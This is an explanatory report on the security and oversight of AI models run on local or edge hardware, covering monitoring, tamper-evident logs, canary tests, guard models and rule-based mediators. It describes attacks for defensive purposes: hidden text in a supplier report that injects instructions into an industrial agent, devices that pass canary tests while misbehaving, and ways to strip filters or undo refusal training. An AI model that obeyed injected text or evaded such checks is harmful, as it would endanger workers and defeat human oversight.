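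Sending the 0.5 GB model to 10,000 cameras through a 100 Mbit/s line at the city's office would take 4.6 days, even if every camera stayed online. A camera that connects at 1 Mbit/s for half an hour a day can receive 225 MB in that time, so it would need three days to download the model, and it would never finish if its software could not resume an interrupted download.

Carrying a drive is often the fastest way to deliver a model. A courier who takes two hours to deliver the 465 GB GLM model moves data at an average of more than 500 Mbit/s, not counting the time to copy it.

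### Withdrawing a model

When a provider suddenly retires a hosted model, a hospital that has just finished testing it has to switch to another. A hospital with a local copy avoids this, but the copy also keeps running after its publisher discovers a serious flaw, until someone replaces it, removes it or lets its key lease expire. If the hospital downloaded an open model anonymously, the publisher may have no way to warn it, so hospital staff have to follow the publisher's announcements.

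The hospital can withdraw a model by issuing a signed list of hashes identifying the models its machines must not load. Ambulances fetch the list when they connect, and a courier carries it to the air-gapped server. The software has to act on the list immediately, because a check that runs only at loading would leave a withdrawn model in memory until the next restart.

Copies of a withdrawn model are easy to miss. A two-slot device may still hold the model in its inactive slot and return to it after a crash. Other copies may remain on the staging machine, backup drives and any spare server. The hospital also has to search its bills of materials for models fine-tuned from it, because a list of hashes will not block them.

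Stopping a model can also cause harm. Oesch and colleagues warn that interrupting a heart monitor may be as dangerous as an attack, and recommend deciding in advance what a disconnected device is allowed to keep doing. For instance, an ambulance crew could use printed protocols, while a medical device may need to switch to a simpler approved model.

None of these measures can recall a stolen copy.

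### Retiring the hardware

Retired machines hold model weights, credentials and often patient data. The Canadian Centre for Cyber Security advises organisations to wipe retired edge devices, verify and document the result, and revoke the devices' credentials. Where the hardware supports it, organisations can use cryptographic erasure, which destroys the encryption key and leaves the data unreadable. This takes seconds, whereas overwriting an 8 TB drive at 200 MB per second takes about 11 hours.

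Cryptographic erasure works only if the drive encrypted everything from the start and no other copy of the key exists. A key kept in a backup would still unlock the drive. A key shared across the fleet would too, which is another reason to give every device its own. The hospital should record where it keeps any recovery copy and confirm that the retired machine can no longer read its own data.

A broken drive may not respond to an erase command. If its encryption key is in a separate security chip, staff can destroy the key there. If the key is inside the drive, they have to destroy the drive, which the Canadian Centre recommends for highly sensitive storage in any case.

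The Canadian Centre recommends remotely wiping lost devices quickly and revoking access immediately. The hospital should assume that someone else has the model until the missing computer connects and confirms the wipe.

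## How can operators monitor systems that are often offline?

An organisation that runs its own machines has to do the monitoring that a hosted service's provider would otherwise do, often with logs that arrive hours or weeks late. If an ambulance computer goes missing, for example, the hospital can revoke its credentials only after someone notices that it has stopped reporting.

### What cloud monitoring relies on

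Cloud monitoring depends on the provider's central view of all requests, ample storage, synchronised clocks and analysts who see events as they happen. General security standards assume similar conditions. For example, the Australian Signals Directorate's *Information security manual* (2026) tells organisations to send logs to a central facility as soon as possible after each event, use an accurate and consistent time source, and keep logs searchable for at least 12 months.

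A live feed of monitoring data lets operators detect problems quickly. *Operationalizing Responsible AI in MLOps and ML Production* (2026), a literature review, describes a network-security system that detected drift, a change in the data reaching its model, within 18 seconds while handling 2,300 requests a second. A camera that connects once a day has to detect urgent problems itself and store evidence of less urgent ones until it connects.

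Logs from an air-gapped AI server that holds patient records or a vendor's weights usually deserve more than low priority, because malicious insiders are a concern. The Australian Cyber Security Centre's *Best practices for event logging and threat detection*, written with agencies from eight other countries, gives logs from air-gapped industrial systems low priority because its list focuses on remote attackers. It makes an exception where malicious insiders are a concern.

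### What to record

The Canadian Centre for Cyber Security recommends that operators define a telemetry schema, a fixed list of what every device reports. The left column follows the Centre's July 2026 guidance, and the right column gives examples of what a change could mean.

| Record | What a change could mean |
|---|---|
| Logins, errors and resource use | An intruder, or a failing component |
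| Firmware and model hashes | An unapproved or failed update |
| Attestation results | Altered software, or expired reference values |
| Sensor health | A dirty lens, a flat battery or tampering |
| Inference counts and latency | A stopped model, or a stranger using it |
| Confidence levels | Drift, damaged weights or unusual inputs |
| Decisions and autonomous actions | Harm that someone needs to investigate |

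The model's hash alone does not identify what a device was running. *Embedded Machine Learning for Microcontroller-Class Edge Devices* (2026) recommends versioning the preprocessing settings and decision thresholds too, because small changes to them can significantly alter a device's behaviour.

Heavy logging can disrupt a device with little memory. For such devices, the Australian Cyber Security Centre suggests using separate sensors or recording their network traffic.

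### How much text to keep

Suppose a hospital's server handles 100,000 requests a day, and each request's prompt, answer and details take up 4 KB. The full log grows by 400 MB a day, or 146 GB a year. The Australian Cyber Security Centre warns that organisations can take up to 18 months to discover an incident, and a log kept that long would take up about 219 GB. An ordinary drive can hold this, so limited storage is not a good reason to discard text on a server.

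A slow connection is more restrictive. Sending 400 MB at 1 Mbit/s takes 53 minutes, so a device that connects for half an hour a day would fall further behind every day.

The table compares three options for the hospital's server, assuming 200 bytes of metadata per request.

| What the server keeps | Per day | Per year | Use in an investigation | Privacy cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full text of every request | 400 MB | 146 GB | Shows exactly what the model received and answered | A second copy of everything staff enter |
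| Metadata only | 20 MB | 7.3 GB | Shows who used which model version, and when | Lower, but it still reveals staff activity |
| Full text of a random 1% | 4 MB | 1.5 GB | Shows typical answers but misses most rare events | Text from about 1,000 requests a day |

HITRUST, whose security framework is common in US healthcare, requires the first option, the exact input and output, along with the time, user, origin and model version. By contrast, *Embedded Machine Learning for Microcontroller-Class Edge Devices* recommends aggregate figures for small devices, such as rejection rates and event counts, that need not include raw personal data.

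A sample can miss an incident. If a fault spoils 50 answers, a random 1% sample has about a 40% chance of including at least one of them (1 − 0.99⁵⁰).

Storing every prompt on site puts text from psychiatry, billing and human resources in one file, outside the access rules of the systems it came from. The hospital may have left the cloud to avoid this risk. A reasonable compromise would be to keep metadata for 18 months (about 11 GB) and full text for 30 days (another 12 GB). The server can encrypt the text with a public key while two people elsewhere control the private key, so that someone who later breaks into the server cannot read old prompts. The drawback is that the hospital would have no text for incidents it discovers more than 30 days later.

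### Protecting logs until they arrive

A device that is often offline needs to store its logs and forward them later. It numbers each entry, signs the entries in batches and holds them in a buffer. When it reconnects, it sends them, and it deletes its own copies only after the receiver confirms that they arrived.

An intruder who controls the device may also control its signing key, and could use it to alter earlier log entries. *Lightweight Tamper-Evident Log Integrity Verification for IoT Edge Environments* (Yağız, Horasan and Yurttakal, 2026) describes a scheme from 1999 in which the device derives a new key for each entry and erases the old one, so an intruder cannot forge earlier entries. However, checking one entry requires computing all the keys before it.

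The second defence is a Merkle tree. The device hashes each log entry, then hashes those hashes in pairs, and repeats this until one hash, the root, covers the whole log. Changing any entry changes the root. An auditor needs at most 14 other hashes to check one entry in a log of 10,000. The root has to be kept where the intruder cannot alter it, such as in a security chip or a remote store.

Yağız and colleagues processed more than 130,000 log entries a second and detected every altered entry. Mathematically, their method will detect every alteration as long as the root is safe. It is less certain that other systems would match the speed, because the test used synthetic logs on a workstation with 32 GB of memory.

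Neither method stops a compromised device from writing false entries after the compromise, and a thief can destroy any data the device has not yet sent. The device should therefore begin each connection by sending the latest root and the number of entries, which takes a fraction of a second and lets the operator tell if entries later go missing. It should then send urgent alerts, followed by routine logs.

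This order matters most where power is scarce. *Sustainable Intelligence for the Wild* (2026) describes a solar-powered river station whose satellite link drained the batteries to their safety cutoff within 72 hours when left on all the time. The station now connects for about two hours a day.

Many systems overwrite their oldest log entries when storage runs out, so an attacker could flood the log to erase evidence. Reserving part of the storage for security events prevents this, and a count of discarded entries shows how much is missing.

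Clocks on offline devices also drift. In *Real-World Deployment and Performance Characterisation of Fog-Based Deep Learning*, Taguta, Nturambirwe and Nyirenda (2026) ran a temperature-prediction model in an apple cold room. Two of their devices' clocks disagreed enough that some messages appeared to arrive before they were sent. Entry numbers preserve the order of events on one device. To compare events across devices, the receiver can record each clock's error when the device reconnects. If a clock was right ten days ago and is now four minutes slow, the timestamp on an entry from day five is probably about two minutes slow.

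### Alert rules that work without a connection

The Canadian Centre advises operators to make sure local protections still work when cloud security services are unreachable. A device can act on simple signs, such as a new outgoing connection or a sudden change in how often the model runs. A failed integrity check should trigger immediate action, while minor anomalies can wait for human review.

The Canadian Centre also recommends a separate baseline of normal behaviour for each class of device. *Edge AI Deployment Beyond Models* (2026) cites research showing that differences in how devices process images can change a model's predictions. A baseline from one camera type could therefore make another type look faulty.

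Laboratory tests suggest that a device can detect badly damaged weights but not most deceptive inputs. In *TERMon*, Sateesan and Dushku (2026) built a small hardware monitor that tracks eight features of each inference, including the input's contrast and the model's confidence. It flags any inference with a feature outside its normal range.

When random changes to a model's 32-bit weights cut its accuracy by about 50 to 74 percentage points, the monitor flagged 66.5–100% of inferences. It flagged about 1% when the changes were harmless, the same as for an undamaged model. But it flagged only 13.6% of images from an unfamiliar dataset and, depending on the attack, 1.3% or 16.1% of successful adversarial examples. The team could not properly assess detection for 8-bit integer weights, which many edge devices use, because random changes to them rarely did enough damage.

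Even a 1% false-positive rate is too high for a single flag to trigger an alarm. A camera that analyses 25 frames a second makes 2.16 million inferences a day, which would produce about 22,000 false flags. Based on Sateesan and Dushku's figures, requiring flags on two of the last three frames would still cause nearly 700 false alarms a day. Requiring four of the last six reduces this to about one every four days, but a fleet of 10,000 cameras would still produce more than 2,300 a day. These estimates treat each frame as independent, but consecutive frames look alike, so false flags probably come in runs and cause more alarms than estimated.

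Baselines also go out of date as equipment wears. *Streaming Failure Forecasting* (2026) describes a simulated robot whose camera could not see its worn fingers. A monitor that kept learning raised an alarm after 3.5 seconds, but a fixed one never did. The researchers chose the example to illustrate the mechanism, so it does not show how often updating helps. Updating could also let a patient attacker make bad behaviour look normal, so someone should approve large changes to a baseline.

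Field evidence on edge systems is limited. Balasubramanian (2026), in *Advancements in Cloud-Native Systems*, mapped 1,794 studies of reliability and scalability in cloud and edge systems. Only 15.8% of those with a clear type of evidence used production data or deployments, and work on edge reliability relied mainly on simulations and testbeds. The review excluded security-only studies. *Future of Edge AI in biodiversity monitoring* (2026) finds that few wildlife surveys report how accuracy changes during a deployment. Operators should therefore run new alert rules silently on their own devices for a few weeks before letting them trigger action.

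### Test inputs with known answers

A canary is a test input with a known correct answer. The operator periodically sends it to a device and investigates any wrong answer. *Nexus* (2026), a system for running models on phones and computers, does this with remote jobs. The server queues a list of prompts, and the device runs them locally, checks its outputs against any expected answers and reports the results. It is more secure to send only the prompts and compare the answers centrally, so that the device never holds the expected answers.

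Using more canaries makes small faults easier to catch. If a fault spoils 5% of answers at random, 20 canaries have a 64% chance of catching it and 60 have a 95% chance.

These odds do not apply to a backdoor, because the canaries may not contain its trigger. Oesch and colleagues add that a compromised device may detect canaries and answer only those correctly, and that anyone who has extracted the model can work out the right answers.

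*Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (Cai, Shi and colleagues, 2025) describes the equivalent trick in hosted services. A dishonest provider could recognise well-known test questions, send them to the genuine model and use a cheaper one for everything else.

Test prompts that look like ordinary traffic are harder to recognise. In *One Token Is Enough*, Bruckner (2026) identified language models by repeatedly sending everyday prompts, such as a request for a random number between 1 and 100, and comparing the spread of answers. An auditor can choose and reword the prompts at the time of the test. With the threshold set to make both error rates equal, the full test wrongly rejected 7.3% of genuine models and accepted 7.3% of impostors. A shorter version with about 120 prompts had an error rate of 10.6%.

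Across the hospital's 40 ambulances, a 7.3% error rate would produce about three false alarms per round, so a failed test should lead to a closer check, not an automatic shutdown. The method also checks only the model's identity, so an approved model with a backdoor would pass.

### Why a correct hash does not show which model answered

A device can store the approved model, report its correct hash and run a different model from another folder. The approved model can also be damaged in memory after it loads, as in the electromagnetic pulse experiments. Oesch and colleagues therefore treat even a trustworthy measurement as a snapshot, which does not prove that a later inference used the measured model.

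Stronger evidence must link the model to a particular answer. *KNOX* (2026) runs the model inside a TEE with a confidential GPU and signs a hash that covers the weights, the input and the output. *Trusted Model Environment for Private Semantic Computations* (2026) has a similar proof of inference. Both designs hash the weights only once per run or at startup, so neither hash would reveal later damage to the weights in memory.

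*Sable* (2026) instead produces a mathematical proof that an output came from a particular model. As built, it suits auditors checking models with public weights, because using it on a closed model would reveal the weights.

Few cameras could run any of these systems, but their operator can rerun a sample of inputs on an approved copy of the model at the office and compare the answers. The device should log a hash of every input and answer before the office chooses the sample, so that a compromised device cannot submit only its good answers. The device has to keep recent inputs until the office chooses. Different processors can give slightly different results, so the operator needs to know how often the answers normally differ.

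### When silence is an alarm

The cold-room trial shows how often harmless faults can interrupt a system. In 24 days, Taguta and colleagues recorded four interruptions of at least 1.5 hours each, which stopped predictions for a total of 79.1 hours. A sensor's battery caused two, a power cable caused one, and a changed network address caused the longest, at 48.7 hours. The site also lost its internet connection for 22.4 hours. The model kept running and logging locally during that time, but a remote operator could not have distinguished the outage from a machine failure.

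This was one prototype in a controlled room, so the rates may not apply elsewhere. But the causes suggest that devices should report separately whether they are switched on and whether their model is producing results. Comparing a silent device with its neighbours also helps.

| What the operator sees | Likely explanation | First response |
|---|---|---|
| Reports arrive, but the inference count is zero | A failed sensor or stopped model | Check the sensor and restart the model |
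| Every device in the area is silent | A power or network outage | Ask the utility or network company |
| One device is silent and its neighbours are not | A local fault, theft or tampering | Send someone to look |
| A device goes silent after reporting an opened case | Theft or unannounced maintenance | Revoke its credentials unless a technician confirms the work |

The time limit should depend on each device's normal schedule. Twelve hours of silence is normal for the river station but not for a camera that reports every 15 minutes. A limit slightly longer than 99% of past gaps between reports for that class of device would be a sensible start. The 30-day limit in the adapted TVM-05 control is for finding outdated software and is far too long for detecting theft.

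### Collecting evidence without a provider

An organisation without a provider's request records should start with records that the attacker probably could not reach. These include firewall logs, door records, the list of imported files, and records of when devices fetched updates or renewed keys. Investigators can check the suspect device's own log against them.

Staff should copy the device's unsent logs and storage before restarting it. A restart erases memory, and reloading the model may repair damaged weights and remove the only sign of an attack. If it is safe, they can disconnect the device from the network but leave it running until a specialist arrives. Investigators cannot simply copy the memory of a TEE, so the software inside it has to export useful logs from the start.

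Operators can also keep logs for too short a time to investigate an incident. The Australian Signals Directorate's 12-month minimum retention period would not cover the start of an incident that takes 18 months to discover.

### Isolating a device without causing harm

The Canadian Centre suggests that smaller organisations automatically quarantine devices when basic rules detect something suspicious. However, Oesch and colleagues warn that needlessly quarantining a heart monitor or a drone can do as much damage as an attacker would. A patient is in danger if the monitor stops, and a drone may crash if it loses its controls, whether an intruder or a security rule is responsible.

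False alarms make this likely. Suppose five devices in a fleet of 10,000 are compromised, and a rule flags 80% of those and 1% of the healthy devices. It would quarantine four compromised devices and about 100 healthy ones.

Security software has itself caused widespread harm, as in July 2024, when a faulty CrowdStrike update crashed Windows computers around the world. *Patient Care Technology Disruptions Associated With the CrowdStrike Outage* measured disruptions at 759 hospitals, although most of the affected services were non-clinical or impossible to categorise.

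The two pieces of advice are compatible if quarantine means removing a device's connections and powers in stages. The table gives illustrative plans.

| Device | First step | What keeps working | When to stop it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language model on a hospital ward | Cut its access to records and email | Staff work without it | Immediately, once staff have saved the evidence |
| Street camera | Reject its data and revoke its credentials | Neighbouring cameras | Immediately |
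| Heart monitor | Block all traffic except alarms to the nurses' station | Bedside alarms with fixed limits | After staff connect a replacement |
| Drone in flight | Refuse new missions and software | Basic flight control and a preset route home | After it lands |

A disconnected device cannot receive a quarantine order, so it needs these rules in advance. Other systems can still reject its data and credentials. For devices that act on the physical world, the Canadian Centre recommends a regularly tested shutdown control that does not rely on the AI.

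### Restoring trust

Before a device returns to service, staff should reinstall approved firmware and software, issue new credentials and check fresh attestation evidence. They can then run canaries on the device and compare its answers with a healthy device's. For the first few weeks, a person should confirm any important action the device proposes.

If a stranger has had physical access to a device, reinstalling its software may not be enough, because the stranger could have altered the hardware. Replacing a cheap camera is usually safer than inspecting it, but an expensive medical device may justify an inspection by its manufacturer.

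The investigation also has to find how the attacker got in. Otherwise, staff may reinstall the same flaw along with the approved software.

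## What replaces the provider's safety filters and limits on use?

Monitoring and quarantine are mostly used after something has gone wrong. A hosted service also tries to prevent misuse by checking who its users are, screening the model's inputs and outputs, and cutting off customers who break its rules. An organisation that runs its own model can rebuild much of this, but the rebuilt filters protect the organisation and do little to protect the model's owner.

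### What a hosted service adds to its model

The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for developers of the most capable models, says its members put safeguards both in the model and in the service around it. Developers can filter dangerous material out of the training data, and they train the model to refuse harmful requests. The effects of these safeguards are included in the weights. Other safeguards, such as identity checks, access levels that depend on the user, and classifiers that screen inputs and outputs, exist only in the service. In an older safety statement, OpenAI gave policy enforcement as a benefit of controlling access through an API.

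The table shows what a hospital with its own server can do about the second kind.

| What the provider does | What the hospital can do | What it loses |
|---|---|---|
| Checks customers' identities | Require staff accounts | Little, since it knows its own staff |
| Gives some users more access | Set permissions by job | Little |
| Limits the rate of requests | Set a limit for each account in the proxy | Any limit on someone who steals the machine |
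| Screens inputs and outputs | Run a guard model | Updates that draw on attacks against other customers |
| Looks for abuse across accounts | Compare its own users; import warnings from others | The view of other organisations |
| Bans accounts | Disable a staff account | Any effect on the same person's use of other copies |
| Shuts off the model | Stop its own server | Any effect on stolen copies |

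Local hardware cannot replace the provider's view of activity across customers. ITPro's *OpenAI turns to red teamers to prevent malicious ChatGPT use* reports that OpenAI has banned accounts over attempts to automate malware campaigns. A hospital would see only the requests that reached its own server. It also gets no warning of new attacks, while a provider may already have seen the same attack fail against another customer. Hospitals could share what they find, but someone has to collect the reports and carry the resulting rules across each air gap.

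### Guard models on local hardware

A guard model, which screens another model's inputs or outputs, can be much smaller than the model it protects because it only has to decide whether to allow or block each one. *A Lightweight Explainable Guardrail for Prompt Safety* (2026) compares a family of small guards called LEG with several others.

| Guard model | Delay per input | GPU memory |
|---|---|---|
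| LEG, smallest version | 7.8 ms | 1.0 GB |
| LEG, largest version | 14.6 ms | 3.1 GB |
| Llama Prompt Guard 2 | 9.2–9.5 ms | 1.0–1.9 GB |
| Toxic-Chat-T5 Large | 32 ms | 3.7 GB |
| GuardReasoner | 26–36 ms | Up to 78 GB |

Two well-known guards, Llama Guard 3 and ShieldGemma, took more than 57 milliseconds. The figures for those two and for GuardReasoner come from earlier papers, so small differences between guards mean little, but the gap in memory is too large to be explained by differences in measurement. The smallest LEG would add about a fifth to the memory needed for the hospital's 4.7 GB language model, while GuardReasoner at its largest would nearly fill an 80 GB data-centre GPU.

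A site with no spare GPU memory could run the guard on other hardware. *COGNIT-Guard* (2026) splits the work between an ordinary processor and a neural processing unit, a small AI accelerator, and treats 50 milliseconds as the usual limit on delay.

A large general-purpose model is slower as a guard than a small guard model. In *Learning Efficient Guardrails for Compliance* (2025), models with 70 and 72 billion parameters took 200 to 300 milliseconds per example. The paper's own small guard must have taken under 26 milliseconds, because it scored 38.9 on the paper's ranking measure, which is the F1 score (an accuracy measure with a maximum of 1) multiplied by 1,000 and divided by the delay in milliseconds.

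Some requests take much longer than the average delay suggests. *Reflex-Guard* (2026) turns each prompt into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, then runs a simple classifier on the list. With logistic regression as the classifier, these two steps took 38 milliseconds. The whole pipeline averaged 53 milliseconds, but the slowest 1% of requests took more than 325. A clerk waiting for a summary would hardly notice a third of a second, but the delay might matter to a machine controller with strict timing, so a safety function should never have to wait for a guard model.

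Long documents are also difficult to screen quickly. The production system in *Persona Guardrail* (2026) has a target of answering 90% of guard calls within 100 milliseconds on a single accelerator. To help meet this target, it refuses prompts of more than 4,096 tokens, which excluded 2.1% of its traffic. The share could be much higher at a hospital, where records are often long. The hospital could split a record into sections and screen each one, but this might miss an instruction that makes sense only when two sections are read together.

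### How many errors a guard makes

*Reflex-Guard* flagged about 95% of the harmful prompts in its test. This measure, called recall, does not count false alarms, which can be severe in the places that most need to discuss dangerous subjects. *COGNIT-Guard* reports that a model with no training for the task wrongly flagged 85 of 238 legitimate questions (35.7%) that contained alarming words. One example was a question about whether posting radical slogans was a crime under a particular law. A guard that reacts to keywords could cause similar trouble in a toxicology ward or a prosecutor's office.

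As in device monitoring, even a low false-alarm rate produces many false alarms when volume is high. Suppose the hospital's server handles 100,000 requests a day, of which 20 are malicious. A guard with 95% recall and a 1% false-alarm rate would catch 19 of the 20 and block about 1,000 harmless requests. Fewer than one block in 50 would be justified, and staff would soon look for a way around the guard. It may be better to block only the clearest cases and log the doubtful ones for review.

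The 5% of harmful prompts that a guard misses also matters more if an attacker can keep trying. If each reworded prompt had an independent 5% chance of passing, 20 attempts would give a 64% chance of at least one success (1 − 0.95²⁰). Locking the account after five blocked prompts would reduce this to about 23%. The hospital can lock its own staff accounts, but it can't limit the attempts of a thief who has a copy of the model.

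### Who can remove a local filter

An administrator can stop the guard model, raise its blocking threshold or send requests directly to the main model. Ordinary model weights run just as well without a guard model. Many of the openly accessible servers described earlier probably never had one.

The safeguards inside the weights are harder to switch off, but they are not permanent. The Frontier Model Forum notes that harmful fine-tuning can undo refusal training, sometimes with only dozens of examples. Filtering harmful material out of the training data leaves less dangerous knowledge to recover, but a user can supply what is missing in the prompt or through fine-tuning.

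A local filter is therefore useful against people who do not control the machine, such as ward staff, patients using a chatbot, and whoever wrote a malicious document that the model later reads. The hospital can make the filter harder for one dishonest administrator to bypass by requiring two people to approve any change to it and by blocking every route to the model except the proxy. But the hospital's management can still remove the filter if it decides to misuse the model.

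A vendor of proprietary weights has one stronger option, which is to include the guard and its settings in the measurements that the hospital's server must pass before receiving the decryption key. An administrator who removes the guard then loses access to the model. This approach has the weaknesses of attestation, including cheap attacks on server memory. The vendor also cannot see what passes through the guard, so a determined customer can test prompts for months without anyone outside noticing.

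### Should providers deploy models where they cannot watch?

OpenAI used this reasoning in its agreement with the US Department of War (formerly the Department of Defense) on AI for classified networks. *Our agreement with the Department of War* (OpenAI, 28 February 2026) describes a cloud-only deployment in which OpenAI runs the safety filters and can update its classifiers, with security-cleared OpenAI staff involved. The company says it is not supplying models for edge devices, where someone might use them for autonomous lethal weapons.

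OpenAI set three limits: no mass domestic surveillance, no directing autonomous weapons and no high-stakes automated decisions. It argues that these limits are easier to enforce in the cloud because OpenAI can independently check compliance there. It also claims that a fully autonomous weapon would require edge deployment.

That last claim is plausible for a drone that must keep working when an enemy jams its signal, but less convincing for a weapon with a dependable connection, because a hosted model could send it commands over the network. Restricting the model to the cloud makes misuse harder and gives OpenAI a chance to see it, but the classifiers still have to recognise what a request is for. A request to find vehicles in a photograph may look much the same for rescue as for targeting.

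On 2 March, OpenAI added contract language against deliberate domestic surveillance and said that intelligence agencies such as the NSA would need a separate agreement. The cloud-only restriction did not change.

A later dispute concerned how often the model should refuse requests. *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No* (Biddle, 2026) describes a contract document, released after a lawsuit, that sought "minimal refusal rates". OpenAI says this was a draft and that it rejected the wording. A government lawyer first confirmed that the document was the signed version, then told the reporter to disregard the confirmation. Neither account suggests that OpenAI agreed to edge deployment, but the episode shows that a powerful customer may try to negotiate away a safeguard even when the provider runs the service.

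In May, OpenAI (2026) said that Codex, its coding agent, would connect to company data stored on-premise on Dell systems. OpenAI has not announced that its model weights will also be available on-premise. An organisation considering such a product should ask where inference takes place, because data stored on its own premises may still be sent to a provider.

AI companies have no common position on limiting or monitoring use. In its dispute with the Defense Department, Anthropic objected to how its models might be used. According to Engadget's *OpenAI strikes a deal with the Defense Department*, the company repeated its opposition to mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons shortly before OpenAI's deal became public. Google already sells Gemini for air-gapped sites. Publishers of open weights can't monitor use once someone downloads the files.

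EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident* reports that OpenAI now monitors its models across most internal and external uses. The change followed a July incident involving Hugging Face, which showed that isolated computing environments alone could not contain highly capable models. A small model that summarises letters poses far less risk, but a customer that puts a very capable agent behind an air gap should still monitor it.

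### The case for local control

A provider that can monitor for misuse can also see confidential work. In *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology*, CISA, the Australian Cyber Security Centre and seven other agencies (2025) advise critical infrastructure operators not to share sensitive data with AI models, especially externally hosted ones. Network diagrams and equipment settings need particular care because they stay useful to an attacker for years. Foreign suppliers may also have to follow orders from their own governments, even against the customer's interests. The agencies suggest asking vendors whether a product can run on-premise or without a constant connection to the vendor's cloud.

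A local guard also gives the customer control over the filter. In the military agreement, OpenAI keeps full discretion over its safety filters and says that it could end the contract if the government broke the terms. The agreement is meant to give OpenAI those powers, but an ordinary customer may reasonably worry that a provider will use them against it. If a hosted filter blocks a toxicology ward's questions about poisons, the ward has to ask the provider for an exception. With a local guard, the hospital can add examples of legitimate questions, test the new version and install it that week.

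Running a model locally gives the hospital privacy and independence, but it also removes the provider's monitoring, much of which protects other people whom a misused model might harm. Little of that protection is probably lost with a 7-billion-parameter model that summarises letters. The case for keeping the provider's monitoring is much stronger for a model that could substantially help someone attack a power grid, but a rule based only on where a model runs would treat both models the same.

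### Putting rules between the model and its actions

Filters check text, and they will miss some harmful text. Microsoft therefore recommends a mediator, which is ordinary rule-based software outside the model. The mediator treats the model's output only as a recommendation and decides whether to carry out each action the model proposes.

The mediator permits only actions on a list and restricts the details of each one, such as which machine it affects and by how much. It also limits how often the model can act. It releases a credential only after approving the action that needs it, and never to the model, so a manipulated model cannot misuse or leak it. Microsoft adds that the operator should protect the mediator and include it in attestation.

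Suppose a factory uses a language-model agent to read maintenance reports and adjust the pressure in a tank. The tank normally runs at 100 pounds per square inch (PSI). The engineers let the agent choose a target between 90 and 120 PSI and change it by up to 5 PSI at most once every ten minutes. A pressure switch wired directly to the pump cuts its power at 150 PSI.

One day, a supplier's report contains hidden text telling the agent to raise the pressure and silence the alarm. The guard model misses it, and the agent starts proposing actions:

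| Proposed action | Deciding check | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Raise the alarm threshold to 500 PSI | Type: the agent may not change alarms | Blocked |
| Set the pressure to 400 PSI | Range: the maximum is 120 PSI | Blocked |
| Set the pressure to 105 PSI | None fails | Carried out |
| Set the pressure to 110 PSI a minute later | Frequency: ten minutes have not passed | Blocked |

The agent could wait between changes and still reach 120 PSI in 30 minutes without breaking a rule, by making four changes of 5 PSI, the first immediately. The engineers should therefore suspend the agent and alert an operator after, say, three blocked proposals in an hour. In this example, the third block would stop the agent at 105 PSI.

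The mediator must get the current pressure from a sensor, not from the agent. Otherwise the injected text could make the agent report 395 PSI, and a change to 400 would look like a small step. The range check would still reject 400 PSI, but the limit on step size would add no protection if it relied on the agent's reported pressure.

If a bug in the mediator lets the 400 PSI command through, the pump starts, but the switch cuts the power at 150 PSI. The switch responds to the pressure in the tank and cannot receive commands from the agent or the mediator. It is a hardware interlock, a physical mechanism that prevents a dangerous state regardless of software commands. A mechanical relief valve could protect the tank if the switch also failed.

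### Protecting the limits themselves

Rule-based software resists prompt injection, but an attacker can change the rules. The Canadian Centre for Cyber Security gives the example of someone changing a safety alarm's trigger from 150 to 500 PSI. Every component would keep working as designed, but the alarm wouldn't sound until the pressure was more than three times the intended limit.

The factory's mediator has the same weakness. Anyone who can raise its maximum from 120 to 500 PSI does not need to deceive the model. The engineers should sign the file of limits, require two people to approve changes, and have the mediator reject an unsigned version. They should also keep the interlock's setting off the network, because if the alarm, the mediator and the shutdown switch read their limits from one networked file, a single edit disables all three.

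The Canadian Centre tells operators to work out the worst possible outcome at every point where AI affects equipment, and to confirm that each point has a fallback that does not depend on the AI. Where there is none, it suggests emergency stops or spring-return valves, which move to a preset position when they lose power. The right position depends on the process, so a fuel valve should usually close, but a cooling valve may need to open.

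### Should the agent control the tank at all?

The 2025 principles give reasons to doubt the factory's design. They cover operational technology, the systems that monitor or control physical equipment. The four principles are to understand AI's particular risks, consider whether the task needs AI at all, set up governance and testing, and build in oversight and failsafes. CISA and the Australian Cyber Security Centre write that language models "almost certainly should not" make safety decisions for such systems, because the models can be unreliable and invent information.

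They also advise limiting AI's active control of equipment unless a person is in the loop. They note that language models typically work on the business side, potentially with data exported from the plant, while predictive models are more common close to the machines. They prefer that the plant push its readings out to the AI system, which has no standing connection back into the plant. The factory's agent would then recommend 105 PSI, and an engineer would decide whether to enter it.

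This is safer than relying on the mediator alone, but a person can become a weak check. If the agent proposed 200 changes in an eight-hour shift, an operator who did nothing else would have 2.4 minutes for each. CISA and its partners warn that people can rely too much on automation, lose the skills to run equipment manually and tire of false alarms. They also warn that when AI controls equipment directly, a problem can escalate before anyone notices.

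Requiring human approval only for significant changes is a sensible compromise. The mediator could carry out a 1 PSI correction within the normal range, send a 5 PSI change to an operator and reject anything larger. The operator should see the tank's own sensor readings beside the agent's explanation, since a manipulated agent can write a persuasive explanation. The agencies also want thresholds at which the plant returns to conventional automation or manual control, so staff need to practise running the plant without the agent.

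### What a mediator cannot catch

Mediation limits what a model can do, but Microsoft acknowledges that it does not make every permitted action safe. Raising the tank's pressure to 120 PSI, for example, is within the rules but could injure a technician working on a loosened pipe. The mediator will block the change only if someone has connected the mediator to the maintenance schedule and written a rule for that case. For high-consequence or irreversible actions, Microsoft calls for independent approval, an interlock or fail-safe behaviour.

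Actions that are safe separately can also be dangerous together. Closing an outlet valve and starting a pump are both routine, but starting the pump while the valve is closed may burst a pipe. Eight tanks could each stay within their limits while together demanding more steam than the boiler can supply. A mediator that examines one proposal at a time would approve every step. The rules therefore have to take into account the state of the whole plant, which makes them longer and harder to test.

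Even good rules can fail if the sensor readings are wrong. The Canadian Centre warns that slightly biased inputs can gradually skew an AI system's estimates without setting off an obvious alarm. If a faulty or altered sensor reads 20 PSI too low, the mediator will treat a tank at 130 PSI as if it were at 110. A second sensor of a different type would help, and the interlock should have its own sensor.

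A mediator also checks only the actions the model proposes. If hidden text causes the factory's agent to ignore signs of a leak, the mediator has nothing to block. The plant's conventional leak alarm has to keep working whether or not the agent reports anything.

Limits on what a model can do don't cover the advice it gives people. A hospital model that can't take any action itself can still confidently tell a nurse the wrong dose, and the nurse can give that dose to a patient. The hospital needs a separate dose check in its prescribing software, with limits set by its pharmacists.

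## How should an organisation adapt and audit its controls?

An organisation that runs its own AI needs a register that lists every control, who is accountable for it and how an auditor can test it. Otherwise the replacement safeguards may all work on the first day but lapse within a year because nobody is responsible for maintaining them.

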